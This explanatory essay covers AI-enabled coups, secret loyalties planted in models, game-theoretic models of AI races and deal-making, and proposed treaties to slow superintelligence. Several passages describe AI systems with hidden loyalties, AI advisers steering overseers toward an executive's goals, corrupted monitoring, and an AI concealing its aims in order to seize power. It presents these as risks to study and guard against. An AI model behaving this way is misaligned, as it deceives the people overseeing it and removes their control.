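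The first two stages are the easiest to stop, but they don't look like a coup, because both are lawful and a government could have good reasons for each. Even Reeves doesn't seem to be planning one at first. By the testing stage, somebody outside the project needs AI nearly as good as his to catch him, so a large lead over all other projects is dangerous at home as well as abroad. The story is least convincing at the automation stage, where AI that obeys one man replaces dozens of research teams and nobody manages to raise the alarm.

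In the Apex scenario from 80,000 Hours, executives gain power without a coup at a company whose AI systems advise the council that is supposed to oversee it. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which would give the combined company 60% of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models run on Apex's technology and predict that blocking the merger would lead to collapse and defeat by China, so the president's proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the executives don't need to seize control openly, though they could.

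Off-switches on robots would not help against this, and neither would soldiers willing to refuse illegal orders, because they would never receive one. Legislators, judges and journalists would need good AI advice from a source that Apex and Paradox didn't control.

### Company leaders, heads of government and military commanders

Company leaders have the best AI by default, but they have no legal authority over the army. If they made military systems loyal to themselves, they would have to keep that loyalty secret, which Davidson considers a serious obstacle. Somebody with a stored copy of the model might discover the loyalty five years later with a new test. Because the company's main model wouldn't control every drone itself, it would also have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and make sure they all obeyed the same people, while military contractors reviewed the designs. Davidson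 thinks this might be impossible.

A chief executive could instead build factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business and then switch them to making weapons. In another Forethought scenario, the switch happens when the government tries to break up an AI monopoly. Junior staff could attempt sabotage too, but *AI Integrity* (2026) describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise. A chief executive with an AI workforce would not have those limits.

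Heads of government start with authority over the armed forces, but they would have to intervene heavily in the companies' work to get exclusive access to AI. They may not need exclusive access, because they can demand loyal systems openly. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones do now. Davidson believes this would violate the intent of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out. The president could then gradually ignore the courts and the legislature, knowing that the robots would break up any protest.

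Political scientists call it an executive coup when a sitting leader removes the checks on his own power. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to authoritarian rule. He thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia, where the leaders have already done at least half the work.

Military commanders have forces at hand but don't build the AI. Forethought imagines an army in which most personnel rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers with clearance to use the best hacking tools break into this system and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The AI system serves the same purpose as Singh's radio station, and the officers don't need robot soldiers.

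Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He suggested two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher because either a company or a president could carry out a coup. He gives similar odds to a takeover by AI itself, so the figure mainly shows how seriously he takes the risk.

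### Restricted access in 2026

Two companies restricted access to AI models in 2026 because the models were so good at hacking. In the spring, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Its staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing could use it. The partners, which included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, received it for defensive work.

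In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities.

Safety is a strong reason to limit early access to Mythos. The model can discover weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help, which helps attackers as much as defenders. If everyone had received it on the same day, attackers could have exploited weaknesses before banks and cloud companies had fixed their systems. Forethought had recommended much the same approach a year earlier, giving access first to the people who secure critical systems.

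These cases show that a few organisations can hold capabilities that everyone else lacks, and that a private company can decide who gets to use them for defence. They are not evidence that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI intends to seize power, and they fall well short of what a coup would require. Several outside companies had Mythos, OpenAI had a restricted model of its own about five months later, and there was no automated army to hack. The risk of a coup depends more on how many people inside each company can use the models without safeguards or monitoring, and a list of outside partners doesn't show that.

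### Safeguards inside a project

Forethought's first remedy is to set rules for what AI may do. Companies would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone bypass a project's security. Government AI would not serve a political party's interests, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup.

But AI that always enforced the law could have drawbacks. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Davidson accepted that obedience to the law could lock in too much. But he said an automated army would have some answer to a constitutional crisis built in, so people should choose that answer carefully.

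Rules do little if a model only pretends to follow them, so Forethought also wants independent auditors to look for secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits that only questioned small open models mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data did better. This supports Forethought's view that auditors need the training data and access to the model's internals.

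Checking a model for secret loyalties might not be enough. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that it may be hard to distinguish loyalty to someone from ordinary knowledge about them, and that an attacker with access to the training process could corrupt the monitoring system too. Companies therefore need security that applies even to their most senior executives. For example, they could have several people review all the code, and take a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect later changes, though this wouldn't reveal tampering that happened before the model was finished.

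The other two remedies are to share access among several groups and to have governments buy their AI from several independent suppliers. Two projects of similar ability could check each other's systems for secret loyalties. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut the robot down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both AIs.

A determined leader might remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't change its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of oversight. It also thinks many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems plausible for someone like Reeves, but less so for someone who wanted power from the start.

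### Objections to the coup scenarios

Some people doubt that the plotters would end up in charge, because an AI that could hide its loyalty to a chief executive could also hide its own aims and take power for itself. Filan argued that even a one-in-twenty chance of this should deter the head of an AI company, who has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson answered that a company might have good tests for hidden aims and trust the results. If the company was wrong, the coup could still succeed, and the AI would replace the new ruler later.

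He did concede to Filan that plotters would probably have to push their AI into the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, and that executives who worried about losing control of it might hold back. Distrust of AI therefore gives some protection, but only while leaders feel it. Once a coup has begun, that distrust doesn't help the public, since ordinary people lose power whether or not the AI obeys the plotters.

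Existing institutions would also resist. Courts, legislatures, the press and rival companies all have power they want to keep, and mature democracies have rarely fallen to military coups. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar replied that these checks developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to a world of vast, very fast AI workforces. Her reply is strongest if AI improves very quickly. If it takes decades, legislators would have time to notice that the army was replacing soldiers with robots and to decide whom the robots should obey. But institutional resistance has always depended on people who could refuse orders, so legislators would have to act before AI replaced too many of those people.

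The remedies also carry a risk, because giving more people access to dangerous AI creates more chances for misuse or theft. Forethought would vary access by capability. Almost everyone would get strategic advice, while staff and auditors would be able to use AI for AI research. Few people would be able to use it for weapons research, and several government bodies would oversee them. This is a sensible compromise between giving access to one person and giving it to millions, though somebody still has to choose the trusted groups. 80,000 Hours points out that stricter oversight of companies might also make it easier for government officials to seize power.

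### If one party to a truce is captured from within

A government can sign a truce without fully controlling its own country's AI. Suppose a president agrees to limit AI development, but the systems that run the laboratories are secretly loyal to an executive. The president could promise in good faith that the country was keeping the agreement while the executive broke it. These systems could also mislead the government about its rivals, perhaps by reporting violations that never happened.

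A coup could change a party's aims too. Davidson thinks today's United States would be unlikely to use a lead in AI to dominate everyone else. Many of the groups that share power there support trade and are friendly towards other countries, and American companies would compete to sell AI abroad at lower prices. A dictator could force the companies to charge an extortionate price and direct the country's whole lead towards his own goals. China might make a deal with the United States under its current system of government and find itself dealing with a dictator a year later. The United States would face a similar risk, because somebody more aggressive could take power in Beijing.

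This makes the commitment problem worse, because leaders who sign an agreement can't bind the people who might overthrow them. Each party therefore has an interest in the others' internal safeguards, such as limits on who can give orders to their military AI, even though these would normally be each country's own business. Forethought suggests that allied nations should help oversee any centralised project, but rivals would probably be much less willing to accept oversight from each other. If they built their AI together instead, they would repeat the first stage of the Reeves scenario on a larger scale.

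## When does each rival gain more from a deal than from a race?

An AI holder that cares only about itself will join a truce if it expects to do better that way than by racing. That depends on its chance of winning, its share under a deal, and how much more dangerous the race would be, since a catastrophe would leave even the winner with nothing. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built simple models of this choice. Most of the numbers in them are invented, but the models help show which beliefs would lead a party to prefer a deal.

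### Why close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability of a disaster for everyone is 1 minus the winner's safety, so a winner that chose a safety of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of causing one.

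A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The weaker team can overtake the leader only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in capability. If it does this by the smallest possible margin, its payoff is roughly the leader's safety minus the gap. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with a probability equal to the leader's safety, and the weaker team values that success at 1 minus its enmity. It is therefore content to stay behind as long as

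safety − gap ≤ safety × (1 − enmity),

which simplifies to

safety ≤ gap ÷ enmity.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, so it sets its safety at the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the race has a 75% chance of ending in disaster. (The weaker team gets 0.05 whether it overtakes with a safety of 0.05 or stays behind with a 25% chance of getting 0.2.) Either halving the enmity or doubling the gap would raise the leader's safety to 0.5. If the teams are exactly level and feel any enmity, they abandon safety completely.

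Both teams would gain from a binding rule that made them fully safe. In the first example, the leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1, while the other team's would rise from 0.05 to 0.2. Both would also want such a rule before they knew who was ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff at that point. For two firms with an enmity of 0.8, the payoff is 0.6 times the average level of safety, so doubling the average safety would double it.

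Even a promise to share the prize would help if the teams believed it. If the winner had to give the loser a fifth of the prize, the leader's safety in the first example would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, because the weaker team would gain less by overtaking.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when nobody can choose how capable to be. Their formulas give these results when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1:

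| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race usually becomes more dangerous as more teams join. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) similarly found, in a model of AI companies competing for a commercial prize, that each company raced harder as the number of companies grew. This held as long as the extra companies did not change how dangerous a given level of industry-wide research was.

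In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster rather than raise it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If capability ranges from 0 to 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

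More surprisingly, the teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. They are usually least safe when they all know everyone's, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But when capability ranges only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams run a 78% risk if each knows only its own capability and a 67% risk if they know each other's too.

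The teams in this model choose their safety once and can't react to each other, so it doesn't show how secrecy affects rivals that can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Restraint was harder to sustain when the firms could hide new capabilities until they deployed them, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded. Secrecy may therefore make an unrestrained race a little safer but also make it harder for rivals to stop racing.

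### What a deal leaves to divide

The models of the race show that rivals could gain from slowing down together, but not how they would share the gain. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting harms both sides. Both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war produces, because they would have avoided the damage.

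Fearon imagined two people who have to divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gave each at least $31. "Bargaining range" is Fearon's term for the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

In an AI race, the risk of catastrophe takes the place of the $20. Suppose a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and if there is no catastrophe, the leader wins 80% of the time. The winner takes everything. A deal carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also, for now, that each party values its share in proportion to its size.

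- If it races, the leader has a 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% chance of everything. A deal pays out 95% of the time, so the leader needs a share of at least 0.56 ÷ 0.95, or about 59%.
- Its rival has a 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% chance of everything, so it needs at least 0.14 ÷ 0.95, or about 15%.

Together they need about 74% to prefer a deal to a race, which leaves 26% to divide between them. Both would gain more from a 70–30 split than from a race. The shares could be income from AI, compute, votes on a council or a mix of these.

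That 26% doesn't depend on who is ahead. It is the 25-point difference between the two risks, divided by the 95% chance that the deal avoids catastrophe. If the leader's chance of winning rose from 80% to 95%, it would need a 70% share and its rival about 4%, which would still leave 26%. Being ahead therefore gives a party a reason to demand a larger share, but isn't in itself a reason to refuse a deal.

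The difference between the risk of a race and the risk of a deal matters much more. If a race carried a 10% risk and a deal carried 5%, the parties would have only about 5% to gain from the deal and divide between them. They could easily lose that much to inspections, lawyers and delay.

Delay is probably the largest of these losses. In Gan's model, three companies racing each other get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. He discounts the future by 0.25% a month, so the extra 51 months reduce the value of the prize by about 12%. In the example above, that delay would reduce the amount left to divide from 26% to 16%. A president who wants results before an election, or an executive who wants to live to see them, might discount the future much faster.

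Gan's model also has a much larger difference in risk, about 75% in a race and 4% under the common rule. Those figures would leave 74% to divide, before subtracting any loss from delay. But the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, so it isn't evidence that a real race would be this dangerous.

### Diminishing returns to wealth and power

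So far we have assumed that half of everything is worth half as much as all of it. But for most people the first million dollars makes far more difference than the hundredth million, and the same may be true of the wealth that superhuman AI could create. If it made the world economy a hundred times larger, a tenth of that economy would be ten times the size of today's entire economy.

Suppose that the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. The leader still needs a deal worth 59% of total victory, but a share of about 35% now provides that. Its rival needs only about 2%. This leaves 63% to divide, compared with 26% before. The range is wider because each side would gain less by going from a large share to everything than it would lose by ending up with nothing.

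Fearon makes the same point about war. The bargaining range is wider when leaders would rather have half of what is at stake than an even chance of all or nothing. He doubts that many heads of state have preferred the gamble, though he thinks Hitler might have.

Diminishing returns are more plausible for money than for military power. A slightly larger army can be very valuable if it keeps a party from being at its rival's mercy. Deals near the edge of the range might also be worthless in practice, because a party with 2% of the world's power could do little if the other party decided to take that too. Because of this commitment problem, a durable deal would probably have to give the weaker side enough power to defend itself, even if that side would accept much less on paper.

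### The Manhattan Trap

Even people who want to win the race may have reasons to avoid it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, and claims that they make the race self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to ensure their own survival.

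If superintelligence would really end nuclear deterrence, a nuclear power that was falling behind would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories first. It might hold back for one of three reasons:

- It might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no need to race either.
- It might not know how far the leader had got, but a project this large would be hard to hide.
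- It might think that it could still win, but then it would be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the leader's research has more reason to attack.

The assumptions also make it more likely that the winner would lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, because rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. Fast progress leaves little time to learn how to control each new system. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people who controlled it might be able to take over the winning state.

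Katzke and Futerman therefore think the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, but would race if it expected the other to race.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. This is why they believe the checks on a treaty don't need to be close to perfect. But that low threshold depends on the 10, which they chose to represent a strong preference for restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one in two.

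The argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. Someone who expects it to give only a modest advantage has less to fear from a race and less reason to join one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs in steps. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff from a mutual race because it is dangerous, and the payoff from racing alone because it might not lead to dominance. After these changes, a state gets 3 if both hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. To change that, racing alone would have to be worse than mutual restraint, as it is for Katzke and Futerman. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum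 point out that an enforced agreement could do this by lowering the payoff from defecting.

They also argue that a government that starts to race gives its rival a reason to do the same, so believing that a race is inevitable can help cause one. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think that is never certain.

### When each side has to decide alone

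The opposite view is that the danger makes no difference to whether rivals race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser alike, so it cancels out when each player compares its options. Only the fear of being beaten then affects the choice, and the players race however terrible the catastrophe would be.

This makes sense if one side's restraint wouldn't make the world safer. In the earlier example, a leader that held back while its rival rushed ahead would give up its 56% chance of getting everything and might still die in the catastrophe. But this isn't an argument against a deal, because a deal changes what both sides do and cuts the risk from 30% to 5%.

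Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the danger of catastrophe can affect whether states race even without a binding deal. In their model, which has not been peer reviewed, two states each choose to race or to pause. A pausing state works as safely as possible and can still win. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, a safe defeat is worth 0. A catastrophe can be worth far less than 0.

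Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states when there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If a catastrophe is worth more than about −1.6, both race. Between −1.6 and −8.9, they face a trust dilemma, so each pauses if it expects the other to. Below −8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh found the same pattern for firms that care only about their own profits. When the risk is low, the firms always end up racing. At intermediate risk they might race or hold back, and at high risk they no longer both race all the time. A more dangerous technology can therefore make restraint easier, if both sides recognise the danger.

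Unequal rivals may also disagree about whether to pause. Suppose that in the model by Roussel and colleagues the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides paused, and a catastrophe is worth −2. The leader prefers to pause, but the weaker state prefers to race because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people behave similarly. Players chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. However, the players bore the risks privately, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a danger to everyone.

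The leader could pay the weaker state to pause. With these numbers, a promise of slightly more than a tenth of the leader's winnings would make pausing as good as racing for the weaker state. The leader's expected payoff would rise from about 0.51 to 0.79. Roussel and colleagues don't include such payments, so their model probably makes an agreement between unequal states look harder than it is.

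### Parties that might still prefer to race

Some people may want sole control for its own sake. This might be true of a founder who wants to shape the whole future according to one vision, or of a government that believes only its own system is legitimate. If both parties valued ruling alone at least 36% more than everything they could share, the 26% in the original example would disappear.

Even parties that want total power could gain by replacing the race with a safer contest. Fearon points out that rivals can use chance to settle a dispute over something indivisible, and that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two AI holders could draw lots for sole control, with the leader having an 80% chance of winning. If the lottery carried the same 5% risk as a deal, the leader's chance of ruling alone would rise from 56% in a race to 76%, and its rival's from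 14% to 19%. The loser would have to accept the result, which is hard to imagine, and the lottery would be terrible for everyone else.

A party might also think its rival's victory would be as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman give an example that works against their own conclusion. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers these two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

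But in this example the United States is choosing between building superintelligence and stopping alone. A deal would be better if it brought the combined risk of catastrophe and Chinese dominance below 10%. The bargaining example already treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, since both are worth nothing, and it still leaves 26% to divide. A leader that raced in that example would face a 44% chance of catastrophe or defeat. If it only wanted to avoid both, it would prefer the deal unless it thought the rival had more than about a 41% chance of winning by cheating.

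Stronger hatred could close the range. If each party thought the other's victory was as much worse than extinction as its own victory was better, neither would gain from making the world safer. Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model the possibility that a party would prefer extinction to a rival's victory. Some people would rather let a rival win than risk extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it would be better to live in slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

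The other two difficulties concern what the parties believe. The table shows how they would change the original example.

| Beliefs and values | Leader needs | Rival needs | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept the original figures | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| Only the leader thinks racing is as safe as a deal | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Both think racing is as safe as a deal | 80% | 20% | Nothing |
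| Both think this, but have diminishing returns | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Each is certain that it would win | 74% | 74% | Nothing |

A party that doubts the danger will demand more, because it thinks it is giving up more. If only the leader has doubts, a deal is still possible, but the gain from it is so small that ordinary drawbacks could cancel it out. If both doubt the danger, there is room for a deal only if there are diminishing returns or racing carries some other risk, such as sabotage or war. With diminishing returns, they might agree to share to avoid losing everything. Doubters who care about wealth may therefore be easier to persuade than doubters who care about military superiority.

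Confidence about winning matters mainly when the parties disagree. If the leader is certain to win and its rival knows this, the leader needs 74% and the rival will accept almost anything, so the remaining 26% is enough for a deal. If both are certain they will win, each wants 74% and no deal can satisfy them. In this example, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than about 136%. They could still reach one if the leader put its chance at 80% and its rival put its own at 55%.

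Fearon replies that two sides can't both be right to expect victory, and that rational parties with the same information should agree about the odds. They could therefore reduce their disagreement by sharing what they know. But each side can get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says. Companies as evenly matched as Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026 have little reason to both be certain of victory, but each knows what its own unreleased models can do and has to guess about the other's.

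## What would a treaty to slow the race require?

Rivals who would both gain from slowing down still have to agree on what each will stop doing, when they can start again and who decides. Two groups have written full proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

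The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the form of a story. The group, which Kokotajlo leads, released it in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China make a deal that holds superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. The authors call their proposal Plan A and recommend it without predicting that it will happen. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, they believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Their plan has four principles:

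- buy time for safety research
- publish frontier research
- let companies in several countries reach similar capability
- keep progress reversible, chiefly by leaving each side able to destroy the other's data centres

Both proposals start with the United States and China and bring in other countries later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

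### A fixed limit or a rising ceiling

The MIRI draft limits the computation used to train AI models. Training a large model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, which inspectors can estimate. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

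These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the maximum computing power allowed, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. A company could keep selling its best model but could not train another like it.

Plan A would instead set a ceiling on AI capability. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train models up to the ceiling in monitored data centres, and people everywhere could use them. Neither country would gain a lead when the ceiling rose, so neither would have to rush to match the other.

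Capability is harder to control than computation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability too, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before training it. A company might therefore exceed Plan A's capability limit by accident. Raising the limit in small steps would make this less likely, though the governments would still have to agree each time on which tests to trust.

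A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model trained at the treaty's limit would be as capable as one that takes 81 times as much computation to train today.

The draft also does little to control how people use existing models. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, it wasn't clear that AI could speed up AI research much. They warned that once it could, a treaty would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Anthropic's staff now report large gains from using Claude, so a treaty signed at the end of 2026 would probably need those more intrusive controls.

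### Banning research or publishing it

The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken its limits. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. A joint technical body would class each kind of research as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

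Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think one discovery could ruin the treaty. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Plan A would make frontier research public. This would prevent projects from hoarding their discoveries, which Kokotajlo argued in 2019 could give one of them a decisive advantage. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the plan's central mechanism and quotes its authors: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Companies could investigate new algorithms as long as they published them, and a joint consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. According to a reader's *Executive summary*, frontier companies would also have to provide access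 to their models.

A government that can see what its rivals are working on has less reason to fear a secret breakthrough. Under a ban, it could be less sure that nobody was close to one, because very few people would be needed to break the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. If such a group succeeded during a ban, nobody else would have a comparable system.

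However, a secret project could read about a dangerous algorithm in published research and use it, while companies that obeyed the consortium could not. The AI Futures Project relies on control of hardware to prevent this. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion.

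That protection would wear off. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two in ten years. The trend may not last that long. Some algorithms also help only very large projects, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests favouring these so that small secret projects would gain little from them. Publishing could plausibly prevent a secret lead for about a decade, which is roughly as long as Plan A requires, but it would be a poor basis for a much longer delay.

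### More chips or fewer

Both proposals would put AI chips in data centres that the two governments can inspect. The MIRI draft covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to register these chips and move them to monitored sites where necessary, but the owners would keep them. The two governments could also limit how many new chips factories made each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty.

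Forethought calculates that under Plan A, a growing supply of chips would raise total compute about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The deal would hold back software progress, so AI would improve mainly by running on more hardware. This is probably safer than improving it through new algorithms, because with plenty of compute, companies can use very large models that reason in words people can read. Smaller models might have to reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read.

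Forethought would still begin by freezing the number of chips and slowly improving the software, partly because a huge stock of chips would make things more dangerous if the deal collapsed. Governments that froze hardware could always build more later, but they would struggle to destroy data centres that their economies had come to depend on. But software is easier to steal than hardware, so Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. While nobody knows, its point that a freeze is easier to reverse than a build-up is a good reason to start with fewer chips.

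### From signing to superintelligence

Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign their treaty soon, so they sketch a six-stage path. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders that they won't be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Next, officials set up secure lines, exchange confidential reports every year and warn each other before large training runs. The governments then negotiate limits and test the inspections, and after that the treaty takes effect. The last two stages are research on how to make superintelligence safe and then building it.

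Trump and Xi's reported agreement on human involvement in military operations would fit into the first stage.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend) and experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add other conditions, such as ones on unemployment or the concentration of power.

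Plan A has a timetable, though the dates belong to a story and are not deadlines.

| When | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Alarming new models convince the United States that it can't control events while the race continues. It proposes a deal and China accepts. Countries declare their compute and pause training while they negotiate. |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in monitored data centres, and the two governments raise the ceiling together. |
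| 2033 to 2035 | AI becomes able to do most office jobs. The United States pays every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million a year after adjustment for falling prices. |
| Mid-2030s | The governments hold the ceiling at the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment and other problems inside secure data centres. |
| About 2040 | Once people are very certain that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, but still run everyday policy themselves. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. |

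The MIRI draft includes nothing like the transfer of power in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the main dangers of going slowly come from people, who might cheat, abandon the deal or start a war. If trustworthy AI could prevent this, the world could safely wait until 2100 for superintelligence. The hurry therefore lasts only while people have to keep the agreement without such AI. But everything would then depend on judging correctly whether the AI is aligned, because a mistake would give nuclear weapons to a machine that only seemed trustworthy.

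### What each party gives up and receives

| Party | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| United States, as leader | Gives up its lead in AI and some secrecy. Gets assurance that China isn't building superintelligence, and a veto over the joint technical body. | Gives up its secret algorithms and most of its lead in compute. Gets the right to audit Chinese data centres, and very fast growth. |
| China, as follower | Gives up the chance to overtake through better training or better chips. Gets an equal veto and easier access to foreign chips. | Gives up secrecy and the chance to win outright. Gets American research, more compute and an enforced tie. |
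| AI companies | Give up larger models and much of their research. Keep their chips and can still sell existing models. | Give up their trade secrets and the freedom to go above the ceiling. Can still train and sell better models as the ceiling rises. |

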